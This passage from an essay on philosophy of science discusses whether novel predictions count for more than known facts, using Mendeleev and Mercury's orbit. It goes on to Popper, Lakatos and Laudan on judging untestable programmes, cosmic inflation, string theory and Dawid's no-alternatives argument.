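Maher thought history showed that scientists give predictions extra weight. In 1869 the Russian chemist Dmitri Mendeleev arranged the known elements by atomic weight and found that similar properties recurred at intervals. He left gaps for unknown elements, and in 1871 he described three of them in detail. Chemists found gallium in 1875, scandium in 1879 and germanium in 1886, all with roughly the properties he had predicted. According to Maher, chemists were sceptical at first but confidently expected the third element after the first two were discovered. As evidence of this change, he cited the Davy Medal, which the Royal Society in London awarded to Mendeleev in 1882. The table already covered 62 elements, so Maher argued that two more could hardly have made such a difference unless chemists gave successful predictions more weight than facts already known.

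The Royal Society gave the medal jointly to Mendeleev and the German chemist Lothar Meyer, who had a very similar table but had not used it to predict new elements. Scerri and Worrall (2001), in *Prediction and the Periodic Table*, found that the citation praises the "marvellous regularity" among known elements and does not mention any new ones. This removes the main support for Maher's claim, though a joint citation might focus on what the two men had in common.

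The three famous successes also make Mendeleev's record look better than it was. He expected gallium's melting point to lie between those of indium and aluminium, but it melts at 30 °C, far below both. In 1904 he predicted that the ether was made of an element with an atomic weight of about 0.17, but no such element exists. That failure came too late to affect chemists in the 1880s, but anyone who now cites the successes as evidence for the power of prediction should count it too.

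The best evidence for Maher's view comes from the historian Stephen Brush, who searched the chemistry journals and textbooks of the time. He found that mentions of Mendeleev's law increased sharply after the discovery of gallium, and that most of the increase was clearly connected with the prediction. Brush concluded that many chemists gave a predicted element more weight than a known one, "but not thirty-one times as much", the ratio implied by Maher's comparison of 62 known elements with two predicted ones. Scerri and Worrall disagree, and argue that fitting argon into the table after its discovery in 1894 mattered at least as much as any prediction. The increase in mentions shows that chemists were paying attention to the law, but it does not by itself show how strongly they thought gallium supported it.

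Even if Brush is right about the chemists, the date of discovery may not be what mattered. Mendeleev worked out the shape of his table from the known elements, without needing gallium. Its discoverer, Paul-Émile Lecoq de Boisbaudran, found it with a spectroscope and without knowing of the prediction, so he might as easily have found it in 1868. Scerri and Worrall consider it bizarre to suppose that gallium would then have supported the table much less.

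### Mercury and the bending of light

General relativity allows a more direct comparison, since it explained an old fact, Mercury's orbit, and predicted a new one, the bending of light. Brush (1999), in *Why was Relativity Accepted?*, found that most physicists who commented in the two or three years after the 1919 eclipse gave the two equal weight. In the following decades, specialists came to regard Mercury's orbit as the stronger evidence, because the measurements were more accurate and the calculation depended on a deeper part of the theory.

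Brush adds a reason why the older fact might count for more. Scientists had tried and failed for more than fifty years to explain Mercury's orbit with Newton's theory, so a good rival to Einstein's explanation was unlikely to appear soon. Few people had thought about the bending of light before Einstein, so a better explanation of it might still turn up. This applies Okruhlik's point about missing rivals to physics, and it gives the history of a theory's competitors a role in judging the theory.

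Brush found only one physicist, Richard Tolman, who explicitly gave the bending of light extra weight because Einstein had predicted it. He also cites one astronomer, Donald Menzel, who took a similar view, but he had not searched the astronomical literature for others. He concedes that the comparison is not quite fair, because the two effects differ in accuracy and theoretical importance as well as in date. His evidence therefore counts against the claim that physicists generally reward novelty, but does not rule out that novelty sometimes influenced them. Novelty certainly influenced newspapers, and the publicity forced physicists to take the theory seriously.

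In 1913, Einstein and his friend Michele Besso used an earlier draft of general relativity to calculate the motion of Mercury's perihelion, as Janssen and Renn (2021) describe in *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury*. This complicates the claim, once made by defenders of the heuristic account, that Mercury supports general relativity because Einstein did not use it. Einstein and Besso first got 1,821 seconds of arc per century, because a mistake about the sun's mass made the result a hundred times too large. The correct figure for the draft theory was 18, less than half of what they needed. Einstein kept quiet about the result and worked on the draft for two more years, which Janssen and Renn consider perfectly rational, although by Popper's rules he should have given the theory up.

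In a letter of November 1915, Einstein listed the 18 seconds among his reasons for abandoning the draft. Weinstein (2022), in *Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence*, argues that Einstein connected this failure with the draft's inability to treat rotation as he wanted, and that the two together led him to drop it. So Mercury did play some part in how he arrived at general relativity. On a strict reading of Zahar's rule, the letter would therefore cast doubt on Mercury's support for the theory.

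That can't be right, as the calculation shows. According to general relativity, the orbit turns during each revolution by an extra angle, in radians, of

6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

Here a is half the long axis of the orbit and e measures how elongated the orbit is. Astronomers and physicists had already measured every quantity in the formula, so Einstein had nothing to adjust. The result is about 0.1035 seconds of arc per revolution. Mercury completes about 415 revolutions in a century, which gives about 43 seconds of arc per century.

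Einstein could still have fitted his theory to Mercury's orbit by trying one set of equations after another until one gave the unexplained 43 arcseconds per century. Choosing among many theories in this way is like adjusting a constant to match the data. But he had reasons unrelated to Mercury for changing the equations, and the new ones also had to agree with everything Newton's theory got right. To judge how impressive the agreement with Mercury's orbit is, we need to know how many other sets of equations would have been equally acceptable. Einstein's letters can help us find out, but the number doesn't depend on what he was thinking.

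### How much of the separation survives

The logical account keeps discovery separate from justification, as long as those who judge a theory count its adjustable parts and its rivals. The temporal account would not keep them separate, because nobody could say how well a fact supports a theory without knowing which came first. The arguments and the two histories give little reason to accept the temporal account. Zahar's heuristic account would also connect justification to discovery, because it makes support depend on what the theorist used to build the theory. Worrall asks instead whether the theorist needed the fact to fix some part of the theory. The theory and the evidence are enough to answer this, so he regards his view as a logical one.

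The lean distinction would hold even if dates or motives affected how much approval a theory deserves, which Leplin (1987), in *The Bearing of Discovery on Justification*, takes to be the traditional distinction's real concern. How much approval a theory deserves would still be a different question from how much it gets.

A theory's origin is still useful as a clue to how much the theory was adjusted to fit the data. *State of the field*, a survey of work on prediction, discusses a scientist who pretends to have predicted data that she had already collected. Her lie changes neither the theory nor the data, yet most people would feel that she had cheated. On Worrall's view, the lie does not change how well the data support her theory, but it misleads everyone who cannot check how much she adjusted it. A specialist who can analyze the theory does not need to know when she thought of it, but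 journal editors and funding agencies often cannot do this analysis, so they have good reason to ask.

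## How to judge a speculative programme before it can be tested

Popper's advice to speculate freely and test strictly does not help scientists judge an idea that people have developed for years and still cannot test. In 1850, more than half a century before Perrin's experiments on suspended grains, atomic theory was still metaphysical in Popper's sense. Knowing this would not have helped a chemist decide whether the theory was worth ten years' work.

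### Criticising theories that nobody can refute

In his autobiography, Popper recalls that in 1934 he considered his belief in a real world "no more than a confession of faith". He had not yet realised that people can argue rationally about ideas they cannot test. He explained how they can do so in "On the Status of Science and of Metaphysics", two talks he published in 1958.

Popper listed five philosophical theories that he considered irrefutable but false. One was determinism, the view that the present state of the world fixes the future in every detail. Another was idealism, which he summed up as "the world is my dream". An irrefutable theory can be false, since determinism and its denial are both irrefutable and one must be false. Nobody can refute the claim that some Latin formula, spoken in the right way, cures all diseases, because nobody can try every formula. Popper still thought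 it more reasonable to reject the claim, because everything we know about diseases counts against it.

Popper proposed treating a theory as an answer to a problem. Critics can then ask whether it solves the problem or only moves the difficulty elsewhere, whether it does better than its rivals, and whether it is simple and fruitful. Kant, for example, accepted determinism for the physical world because he thought it followed from Newton's theory, though he never reconciled it with moral freedom. Showing that it does not follow would remove his reason for accepting it.

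This kind of criticism is weaker than refutation, since determinism might still be true and someone else might have a better argument for it. It also requires some history, because critics need to know what problem a theory was meant to solve. They do not need to know what went on in its author's mind, so Popper could use this history without giving up his separation of logic from psychology.

### How metaphysics guides research

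Popper gave metaphysics a larger role in the *Postscript*, a sequel to *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*. He sent it to the printers in 1956, but it did not come out until 1982–83. Its last chapter describes what he called *metaphysical research programmes*. By his definition, quoted in *Is Darwinism a Metaphysical Research Program?* (Dolbeault 2024), such a programme combines a view of which problems are most pressing with a general idea of what a satisfactory solution would look like.

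What seventeenth-century scientists considered a satisfactory solution affected how they explained the tides. Galileo belonged to a tradition that rejected astrology, including the belief that heavenly bodies influence the earth. He therefore could not accept that the moon causes the tides, and tried to explain them by the earth's motion alone. Kepler accepted such influences and believed that a power from the sun moves the planets. Newton's gravity was also an influence of this kind, and Popper thinks this is why Newton was reluctant to accept his own theory. Physicists gave up the ban on such influences because a theory that broke it was so successful, though no experiment ever refuted the ban.

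Popper's colleague John Watkins explained in 1958 how an irrefutable doctrine can conflict with science. No observation can refute the doctrine that every event has a cause, because the cause may be hidden, and none can prove it, because there are always more events to check. But the doctrine conflicts with any theory in which some events have no cause. Quantum mechanics, as most physicists interpret it, implies that nothing determines when a radioactive atom decays. The success of quantum mechanics in tests therefore counts indirectly against the doctrine, though a defender can still look for an interpretation with hidden causes.

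Joseph Agassi, a former student of Popper's, argued in 1964 that metaphysics also helps scientists choose their problems. They could test countless hypotheses, but most are of no interest, and they prefer those that bear on a disputed picture of the world. Michael Faraday, for example, believed that all the forces of nature are connected. In 1845 he found that a magnet can affect light passing through glass. A few years later he dropped heavy objects to see whether gravity would produce an electric current in a coil of wire, but found none. He wrote that the negative results "do not shake my strong feeling" that gravity and electricity are related.

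Scientists can therefore judge metaphysical speculation to some extent, by checking whether it conflicts with well-tested theories and comparing how well rival programmes solve their problems. But Faraday could not have used these checks to determine how many failures should make him stop.

### Popper on Darwinism

In his autobiography, Popper called Darwinism "not a testable scientific theory, but a metaphysical research programme". By Darwinism he meant the explanation of evolution by natural selection. He did not doubt that species had evolved, and he considered the study of their history scientific.

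Popper argued that Darwin's theory does not really predict a variety of species. He imagined that scientists find life on Mars and that it consists of only three species of bacteria. Biologists would say that only these three were well enough adapted to survive, and they would say the same if there were only one. It also explains little to say that surviving species are adapted, if biologists measure adaptation by survival. Popper thought the theory's only real prediction was that evolution is gradual. Yet he called the theory invaluable because it helps biologists investigate, for example, how bacteria become resistant to penicillin.

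Research on bacteria shows how a broad programme can lead to a narrow test. In 1943 Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück investigated how bacteria become resistant to a virus. Contact with the virus might make some bacteria resistant, or a few might already be resistant because of chance mutations. Luria and Delbrück grew many separate cultures, each from a small number of bacteria, then exposed them all to the virus.

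If contact with the virus causes resistance, every bacterium has the same small chance of becoming resistant, so the cultures should give similar numbers of resistant colonies. If mutations happen by chance during growth, a culture with an early mutation will contain many resistant descendants, while others will contain none. In one experiment, 20 cultures gave an average of 11 resistant colonies. If contact caused resistance, nearly all should have given between 4 and 19, but eleven gave none and one gave 107.

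This result counts strongly against the idea that contact causes resistance. The opposite result would not have refuted Darwinism, because Darwin believed that organisms can pass on characteristics they acquire during their lives. Darwinism suggested what to investigate and what kind of answer to look for, while the experiment tested a specific hypothesis.

In 1978 Popper published what he called a recantation, in which he wrote that he had changed his mind about "the testability and logical status" of natural selection. *Karl Popper on the scientific status of Darwin's theory of evolution* (Matt, 2010) reprints the passage. Popper still regarded natural selection as a successful research programme.

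Dolbeault argues that Popper had changed his mind less than this suggests. Popper now distinguished two versions of the theory. The narrow version leaves out sexual selection, in which a feature spreads because it attracts mates. He considered this version testable but false, because it cannot explain features such as the peacock's tail. He still thought the broad version, which includes sexual selection, was very hard to test. Biologists use the broad version, so on Dolbeault's reading Popper's original verdict still applied to their theory.

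That verdict seems too severe. Darwin wrote that his theory would be annihilated if anyone proved that a feature of one species had formed solely for the good of another. Such a case would count against the broad version too, because the feature would not help its owner survive or mate. But Popper judged Darwinism largely by how much it helped biologists, which people can assess even when they disagree about whether the theory is testable.

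### Lakatos's progressive and degenerating programmes

Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian-born philosopher who taught with Popper at the London School of Economics, proposed a general way to assess a programme's record. His main essay on the subject is in the 1970 volume he edited with Musgrave.

Lakatos judged a whole series of theories instead of one theory at a time. The theories in a programme share a *hard core* of assumptions that researchers have decided not to give up. When predictions fail, they change other assumptions, which form a *protective belt* around the core. They also have a *positive heuristic*, a rough plan for improving the belt. Lakatos therefore allowed scientists to protect the hard core from falsification, while Popper's rules forbid them to protect any statement.

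One of his examples was Newton's programme, whose hard core consists of the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. Newton began with one planet moving around a fixed sun. He knew this model was wrong, because by his own third law the planet pulls on the sun as hard as the sun pulls on it. In his next model, both bodies circled their common centre of gravity, which for the sun and Jupiter lies just outside the sun's surface. He later included several planets, gave them size and let them pull on one another. Newton could foresee most of these improvements, so he had no reason to abandon his laws when an early model disagreed with observations.

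A programme is *progressive* if changes to its belt lead to new predictions and at least some of them succeed, as happened with Neptune. It is *degenerating* if its members only adjust the belt to fit facts that other people have discovered.

Lakatos later applied this standard to the Copernican revolution, where the verdict depends on what counts as a new prediction. If a new prediction must concern a fact that nobody knew, Copernicus's programme had no striking success until 1610, when Galileo saw the phases of Venus. On Zahar's heuristic account, known facts also count if the theorist did not use them to build the theory. The programme was then progressive in 1543, because the planets' apparent backward motions follow from the earth's own motion. Zahar's version is more useful for judging speculative programmes, since they can earn some credit before anyone can make new observations.

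The usual objection to Lakatos is that he set no time limit. In 1815 the English physician William Prout suggested that the atomic weight of every element is a whole-number multiple of hydrogen's. Chlorine's is about 35.5. Prout's supporters blamed impure samples, but purer chlorine gave the same figure. By 1860 the Belgian chemist Jean Stas, who had begun as a believer, called the hypothesis an illusion. Then in 1919 Francis Aston found that chlorine is a mixture of atoms with weights very close to 35 and 37. About three-quarters are of the lighter kind, and

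0.75 × 35 + 0.25 × 37 = 35.5

Prout's supporters were right that chlorine was a mixture, but wrong to think that ordinary chemical methods could purify it. Prout's hypothesis looked hopeless for decades, though it was close to the truth.

Feyerabend concluded that Lakatos's standards have no force, because if scientists may wait for a degenerating programme to recover, they can always wait a little longer. Lakatos accepted that they may reasonably stay with such a programme, provided they admit its record is poor. He added that journals may refuse to publish their papers and foundations may refuse them money.

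A scientist can reasonably think that an idea deserves more work while a foundation reasonably prefers to fund a better one, because money spent on one programme cannot be spent on others. Lakatos's standards can help the foundation decide, though they cannot show when an idea can no longer succeed.

### Pursuing a theory without believing it

In 1977 Larry Laudan introduced the term *context of pursuit* for the question of whether to work on a theory. He thought scientists should accept the theory that has solved the most important problems, but may pursue one that is solving problems faster. Suppose an old theory has solved 100 problems and now solves one a year, while a new theory has solved only ten, all in the last two years. A scientist could rely on the old theory while working on the new one. This distinction would explain why anyone ever leaves a successful theory for an untried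 one.

Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, object that a programme may progress slowly only because few people are working on it. After a productive first decade, research on general relativity stagnated from about 1925 to 1955, then revived with great success. By Laudan's measure, the theory was not worth pursuing then. Laudan could count progress per researcher instead, but that would still measure past results, and a promising idea may not have any yet.

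Cabrera, in *String Theory, Non-Empirical Theory Assessment, and the Context of Pursuit*, explains how pursuing a theory differs from believing it:

- People cannot usually decide to believe something, but a scientist can decide to apply for a grant and start an experiment.
- It is irrational to believe ten hypotheses that exclude one another, but reasonable to work on all ten to find out which is true.
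- Scientists can pursue theories that they know cannot all be true. General relativity and quantum mechanics contradict each other in their present forms, yet physicists work on both.
- An idea may be too vague to believe but clear enough to develop. A chemist in 1850 could work on atoms without a definite account of what they were.

The division of labour adds another difference. Suppose four research teams are available to work on two rival theories, one with a 60 per cent chance of being true and the other with a 20 per cent chance. If a theory is true, one team has a 50 per cent chance of establishing it, and each further team halves the remaining chance of failure. The figures in this table are invented.

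| Teams on the likelier theory | Teams on its rival | Chance of establishing the likelier theory | Chance of establishing its rival | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 56% | 0% | 56% |
| 3 | 1 | 53% | 10% | 63% |
| 2 | 2 | 45% | 15% | 60% |

The best choice is to put one team on the rival, even if all four teams think it is probably false. The philosopher Philip Kitcher made this kind of argument in 1990. It gives a community of scientists a reason to support minority programmes, but it depends on their being able to estimate how likely each theory is.

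In *Heuristic appraisal*, Nickles (2006) asks whether judgements of promise belong to discovery or to justification. He divides justification into *epistemic appraisal*, of how well evidence supports a theory, and *heuristic appraisal*, of how promising the theory is for further work. Laudan's use of a third context for judgements of promise seems clearer, because calling a theory promising neither describes how someone thought of it nor implies that it stands up to the evidence. Scientists therefore need separate reasons for choosing which ideas to develop.

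### Promise as a matter of costs and benefits

Duerr and Fischer base their account of these reasons on Peirce's remark that hypotheses come in a flood and that testing each one takes a lot of resources. They propose weighing what scientists could learn from an idea against the time, money and mental effort that pursuing it would take.

In a few cases the benefit is almost guaranteed. Before physicists found the Higgs boson in 2012, they knew that without it their theory gave impossible probabilities, greater than 1, for some high-energy collisions. The Large Hadron Collider could reach roughly those energies, so it would find either the Higgs boson or signs of something else that kept the probabilities from exceeding 1.

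Most speculative programmes offer no such guarantee, so Duerr and Fischer look for virtues much like those on Kuhn's list, such as explanatory power, unity and coherence with other knowledge. The standards are looser than for accepting a theory, because a theory doesn't need to have these virtues yet, only a good prospect of having them. Simplicity is also easier to defend here, because a simple theory usually takes less effort to develop and test, even if its simplicity doesn't make it more likely to be true.

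### The case of cosmic inflation

Wolf and Duerr (2023), in *The Virtues of Pursuit-Worthy Speculation*, apply this approach to inflation, the theory that the universe expanded enormously in the first fraction of a second. Physicists proposed it around 1980, and it became a leading research programme within a few years, about two decades before observations began to support it.

One of its attractions was an explanation of why space is so nearly flat, meaning that Euclid's geometry holds over very large distances. Cosmologists measure departures from flatness by

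Ω = k / (aH)²

where k depends on the type of curvature, a is the scale of the universe and H is its rate of expansion. In the early universe without inflation, a grows as the square root of time and H falls in proportion to time. Any departure from flatness therefore doubles whenever the age of the universe doubles. Measurements put the present departure at less than about half a per cent. To be so small now, it must have been about one part in 10¹⁶ when the first atomic nuclei formed. During inflation, H stays nearly constant while a grows exponentially. If a grows by a factor of 10²⁶, the departure shrinks by a factor of 10⁵², so space ends up almost flat from nearly any starting point.

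Inflation also explains why radiation from opposite sides of the sky has the same temperature to about one part in 100,000. In the older model, the regions that emitted this radiation had never been close enough to exchange heat. With inflation, they were in contact before the expansion drove them apart.

Neither fact contradicted the older model, which fits the observations if the universe happened to begin nearly flat and uniform. Alan Guth, one of the inventors of inflation, acknowledged this for the uniform temperature. Some critics therefore deny that there was any problem to solve. Whether a special starting state needs explaining depends on one's idea of a satisfactory explanation, and Popper thought that a metaphysical research programme provides such an idea.

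Wolf and Duerr argue that inflation was worth pursuing because it made the present universe depend less on special starting conditions and connected cosmology with particle physics. It also offered an account of how galaxies began, in which tiny quantum fluctuations stretched to enormous sizes and gravity later gathered matter around them. Simple versions of the theory predict that the fluctuations should be almost, but not exactly, equally strong at all sizes. The usual measure of this would be 1 if they were exactly equal, and the Planck satellite found about 0.965.

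The critics include Paul Steinhardt, who helped develop the theory. They point out that astronomers have not found the gravitational waves that many versions predict, and that inflation may need special starting conditions of its own. Guth and his colleagues concede that inflation is a class of models, so a failed prediction may eliminate only some of them. Wolf and Duerr reply that these objections often confuse whether the evidence confirms inflation with whether cosmologists should go on studying it. The sides are closer on the second question than they seem. When another physicist said that alternatives deserve more attention, Guth agreed, but denied that any was as good as inflation.

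### Whether promise is too easy to claim

Wolf and Duerr defend a programme that most cosmologists had already adopted, so it is not surprising that they find virtues in it. A fairer test of their approach would include programmes that looked promising and failed. Kepler's scheme of five regular solids, for example, left room for exactly six planets, the number then known. It was simple and unified, and it explained a fact that nobody else had explained, but it was false.

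Duerr and Fischer could reply that a promising programme can still fail, and that they also count by-products as benefits. Kepler's search for geometrical order, for example, eventually led him to his third law. But advocates can hope for useful by-products from almost any research, so the by-products defence works only when they can name some.

Duerr and Fischer require judges of a programme to be competent and impartial, and to weigh its virtues consistently with their verdicts on other cases. A physicist who excuses her own theory's lack of tests because it is unified must do the same for an equally unified rival. This is a useful check on special pleading. Impartiality is harder to secure, because the people who understand a programme best have often spent their careers on it. Duerr and Fischer also accept that reasonable judges may weigh the virtues differently, so their account will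 not settle every dispute.

A stricter check would be to ask advocates what they expect to achieve and by when. Even without new experiments, they can miss a target by failing to complete a calculation or by getting an answer that conflicts with what astronomers already know. In 1982, cosmologists calculated the fluctuations that the leading version of inflation would produce. The pattern looked right, but the fluctuations were far too strong to fit the universe we see, so they had to give up that version. Missing one target doesn't necessarily refute the whole programme, but repeated failures would give a foundation good reason to fund a rival.

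## String theory as a test case

String theory has gone far longer without a decisive test than cosmic inflation did, and its advocates have not met some of the goals they set themselves. In the theory, the smallest constituents of matter are tiny strings, not points. Just as a violin string sounds different notes when it vibrates in different ways, a fundamental string would appear as an electron, a quark or some other particle depending on how it vibrates.

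Physicists first used strings to explain the strong force, which holds atomic nuclei together. In 1968 Gabriele Veneziano found a formula for how certain particles scatter under this force. By 1970 Yoichiro Nambu, Holger Nielsen and Leonard Susskind had shown that the formula follows if these particles are vibrating strings. This first version of string theory was testable, and experiments at higher energies soon contradicted it. Most physicists then left it for a theory of quarks.

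The model also implied a massless particle with two units of spin, which matched nothing in the nuclear experiments. In 1974 Joel Scherk and John Schwarz pointed out that the *graviton*, the particle that physicists expect to carry gravity, should have these properties. They proposed that strings explain all the forces, and made the strings about 10²⁰ times shorter than in the original model.

String theory appeals to physicists because their two best theories do not fit together. General relativity describes gravity, and the *Standard Model* of particle physics describes the other three forces. When physicists treat gravity as an exchange of gravitons between point particles, they get infinities they cannot remove. Calculations with strings seem to avoid these infinities. Physicists rarely need both theories at once, but they do for black holes and the very early universe.

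String theory became popular after 1984, when Schwarz and Michael Green showed that it avoids a type of inconsistency that many physicists had expected to be fatal. The theory could have failed this check for contradictions, which is the kind of test Popper put first.

### Energies, dimensions and solutions

Strings would be about 10⁻³⁵ metres long. To see anything that small, physicists would need collisions with an energy of about 10¹⁹ GeV (billion electronvolts). The Large Hadron Collider reaches about 14,000 GeV, roughly 700 trillion times less.

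The theory is also consistent only in ten dimensions, nine of space and one of time, but we observe four. String theorists usually suppose that the other six are curled up too small to notice, just as a garden hose looks like a line from far away.

The way these dimensions curl up determines which particles exist and how strong the forces are. String theorists once hoped that the theory allowed only one way, which would have let them calculate the constants of nature. They now often cite a figure of 10⁵⁰⁰ solutions. A count that large would result if 500 whole numbers described each solution and each number could take ten values. Nobody knows which solution, if any, describes our universe.

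The theory is also unfinished. Its five known versions appear to be different descriptions of one underlying theory, which physicists call M-theory and barely understand. According to *Realism and Ontology in Quantum Mechanics and String Theory* (2025), nobody knows its fundamental equations of motion, so nobody can derive its observable consequences directly from its basic principles.

### Three philosophical verdicts

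In *String Theory and General Methodology; a Reciprocal Evaluation*, Johansson and Matsubara (2009) asked how followers of different philosophies of science should judge string theory.

A strict positivist would dismiss string theory as metaphysics, because nobody can verify it. A later positivist, who regards theories as tools for prediction, would consider it as good a tool as general relativity and the Standard Model if it reproduced all their results, but no better until it predicted something new. Such a positivist would also have little reason to want one theory of all the forces, except to make calculations easier.

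Johansson and Matsubara do not let the strict positivist reply that a big enough accelerator could verify string theory in principle. This seems too harsh, since Schlick required only that a test be possible in principle. The milder verdict, that string theory as a tool has predicted nothing new, holds whether or not that reply is allowed.

A Popperian would call string theory a legitimate project, because scientists may speculate freely in the context of discovery. But a Popperian would add that it has not yet produced a scientific theory, and that string theorists should say so openly. On this view, string theory resembles atomism before experiments could test it.

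For a Lakatosian, the hard core of the string theory programme includes the assumptions that the basic objects are extended, that quantum mechanics is correct, and that nature has *supersymmetry*, a principle that gives every known type of particle a partner. When string theorists failed to calculate the constants of nature, some proposed that a vast number of universes exist, each with its own constants, and that we live in one of the few that permit life. Johansson and Matsubara consider this a degenerating move, because known facts forced it and the hard core did not require it. But Lakatos advised scientists to leave a degenerating programme for a progressive one. No rival theory of quantum gravity has had empirical success either, so his advice gives string theorists no reason to leave.

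This verdict gives string theory too little credit for gravity. On Zahar's heuristic account, the theory deserves some credit because nobody deliberately put the graviton into it. Johansson and Matsubara themselves say that this success counts strongly in the theory's favour, and compare it to Einstein's explanation of Mercury's orbit. The comparison is generous, since Einstein had nothing to adjust, whereas Scherk and Schwarz used the known strength of gravity to set the length of the strings. Because string theory is supposed to agree with general relativity at ordinary energies, Mercury's orbit also cannot be evidence for one over the other.

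### Why six dimensions?

Popper's rules forbid ad hoc assumptions, and string theory seems to make one. The theory needs ten dimensions but we see only four, so string theorists assume that the other six are curled up out of sight. Johansson and Matsubara ask whether anyone could test independently that exactly six are curled up. They find that this can't be decided at present, though they still feel that the number is ad hoc. The American physicist Richard Feynman had the same suspicion and asked why all ten dimensions should not curl up.

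The ten dimensions are not ad hoc, because the theory is inconsistent without them. The claim that the extra dimensions are curled up is more suspect, since it saves the theory from an obvious conflict with experience. Under Popper's rule, that claim is ad hoc unless it has other testable consequences.

It does, because gravity would spread into the extra dimensions too. In ordinary space, gravity at a distance r spreads over a sphere whose area grows as r², so its strength falls as 1/r². If there are n extra dimensions of size R, then at distances much shorter than R it should fall as

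1 / r²⁺ⁿ

With six extra dimensions of equal size, halving the distance would make gravity 256 times stronger instead of four. In the late 1990s some physicists suggested that a few of the dimensions might be nearly a millimetre across. By 2020, experimenters measuring the attraction between small masses had confirmed the ordinary law down to about a twentieth of a millimetre. If the dimensions are 10⁻³⁵ metres across, no experiment of this kind could detect them.

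Versions of string theory that specify a large enough size for the extra dimensions are testable, and experimenters have refuted some of them. The bare claim that six extra dimensions of some size exist is more like the claim that sea serpents exist, because no failed search can refute it. So the assumption of extra dimensions can lead to testable theories, but its defenders can always respond to a refutation by proposing a smaller size.

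The number six also depends on observation, as the wavelength of sodium light does in the wave theory. String theorists observe the number of visible dimensions rather than derive it, so seeing four is no evidence for their theory. Feynman's question remains fair until they can derive why four stay large.

### What falsifiability can decide

Johansson and Matsubara conclude that falsifiability in principle cannot settle the dispute between critics who think it is time to give up on string theory and defenders who do not. Susskind, a defender, calls the critics "Popperazzi" and lists hypotheses that once seemed untestable but later passed tests. Johansson and Matsubara point out that he is betting that string theory will one day meet Popper's requirement, not rejecting the requirement.

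They are right that the criterion sets no deadline, but their conclusion takes for granted that string theory is falsifiable in principle.

Chakrabarty (2023), in *Is Falsifiability a 'Blunt Instrument' for Modern Physics?*, argues that string theory is falsifiable and worth pursuing. The title refers to the physicist Sean Carroll, who called Popper's criterion a blunt instrument and took it to demand predictions that experiments can refute unambiguously. Chakrabarty replies that Popper distinguished the logical sense of "falsifiable" from a practical sense, in which someone could prove a theory false beyond dispute. Popper's criterion uses only the logical sense. String theory meets it, in Chakrabarty's view, because a powerful enough accelerator could in principle show whether particles are loops.

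The main difficulty in testing string theory is that string theorists disagree about what it rules out, not that refutations are inconclusive. Naming an observation that would contradict the theory requires deducing what it rules out. String theorists disagree, for example, about dark energy, which makes the expansion of the universe speed up. In 2003 Shamit Kachru and colleagues argued that string theory has an immense number of solutions in which dark energy is constant. In 2018 Cumrun Vafa and colleagues conjectured that it has none. Constant dark energy would refute string theory if Vafa is right, but not if Kachru is.

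A theory with 10⁵⁰⁰ solutions can still be falsifiable if all of them rule out the same possible observation. Until physicists know whether string theory's solutions do, neither its critics nor its defenders can claim that Popper's criterion supports them.

Chakrabarty also argues that people who want to exempt string theory from tests are looking for reasons to believe it, whereas Popper looked for criticism. Critics can raise useful objections without waiting for a new accelerator. Feynman, for example, complained that string theorists could not explain some two dozen numbers that experimenters had already measured, such as the masses of the quarks. This is a stronger objection than the lack of experiments, because string theorists had themselves set out to calculate such numbers.

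### Dawid's reasons for trust

Many string theorists nevertheless have considerable confidence in their theory. Richard Dawid, a physicist who became a philosopher, thinks that some of it is justified. Dawid (2017), in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics*, relies on observations about how research has gone, rather than observations that the theory predicts. His three arguments are:

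- *No alternatives.* Physicists have searched hard for another theory that solves the same problem and have not found one.
- *Unexpected explanations.* The theory turned out to explain things that nobody designed it to explain, such as gravity.
- *Track record.* Earlier theories in the field that had this kind of support tended to pass their tests later.

All three support the intermediate conclusion that very few theories could solve the problem. If so, scientists will find no alternatives, the theories they do find will often succeed, and a theory built for one problem will tend to solve others. Dawid's best example is the Higgs boson, which most particle physicists expected long before they found it.

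Dawid admits that each argument is weak on its own. Physicists may have found no alternatives because they were not clever enough. The new theory may differ from the theories that succeeded before, and two problems may share a solution for reasons that have nothing to do with this theory. But a good track record suggests that physicists are clever enough, and the search for alternatives helps to identify which past theories are comparable.

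Dawid leaves beauty and gut feeling off the list because nobody can measure them reliably and he sees no observation that connects them with success. He also limits his arguments to theories that will make testable predictions once physicists understand them properly.

### The no-alternatives argument in numbers

Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, prove that a failed search for rivals can make a theory more probable. Their proof uses four variables:

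- T: the theory is empirically adequate, meaning that it agrees with all past and future observations.
- F: scientists have not found an alternative.
- Y: the number of alternatives that exist, whether or not anybody has thought of them. Each must fit the existing data and make different predictions.
- D: the difficulty of finding alternatives, including the limits of scientists' abilities.

They make five assumptions:

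1. For someone who already knows Y, learning F does not change the probability of T.
2. D is independent of Y.
3. More alternatives never make F more likely, and greater difficulty never makes it less likely.
4. More alternatives never make T more likely.
5. There are at least two possible values of Y such that the larger one makes T less likely and, at some level of difficulty, F less likely too.

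It follows that P(T | F) is greater than P(T). The proof shows that P(T and F) − P(T)P(F) is a sum of terms of the form

dⱼ yᵢ yₖ (tᵢ − tₖ)(fᵢⱼ − fₖⱼ)

with one term for each difficulty j and each pair of numbers i < k. Here dⱼ is the probability of difficulty j, and yᵢ is the probability that there are i alternatives. If there are i alternatives, tᵢ is the probability of T, and fᵢⱼ is the probability of F at difficulty j. By assumptions 3 and 4, neither bracket is ever negative, and assumption 5 makes at least one term positive.

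In an example with invented figures, a theory has either no alternatives or nine. It has a 90 per cent chance of being adequate if there are none, and 10 per cent if there are nine. The search for alternatives is equally likely to be easy or hard. If nine exist, scientists miss them all 10 per cent of the time in an easy search and 90 per cent of the time in a hard one, an average of 50 per cent. The table shows how a failed search affects three people who start with different opinions.

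| Initial probability of no alternatives | Theory adequate, before the search | Theory adequate, after it fails | Search was hard, after it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | 12% | 89% |
| 20% | 26% | 37% | 77% |
| 60% | 58% | 70% | 60% |

In the middle row, the chance of a failed search is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. The probability that there are no alternatives rises to 0.2/0.6, or one-third, and the probability that the theory is adequate rises to ⅓ × 0.9 + ⅔ × 0.1, or 37 per cent.

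The failed search raises the theory's probability in every row, as the theorem requires, but by at most 12 percentage points, much less than the difference between the rows. A high final probability therefore depends mostly on the initial one, and someone who starts at 1 per cent learns mainly that the search was hard. Dawid and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest using the field's track record to set the initial probability.

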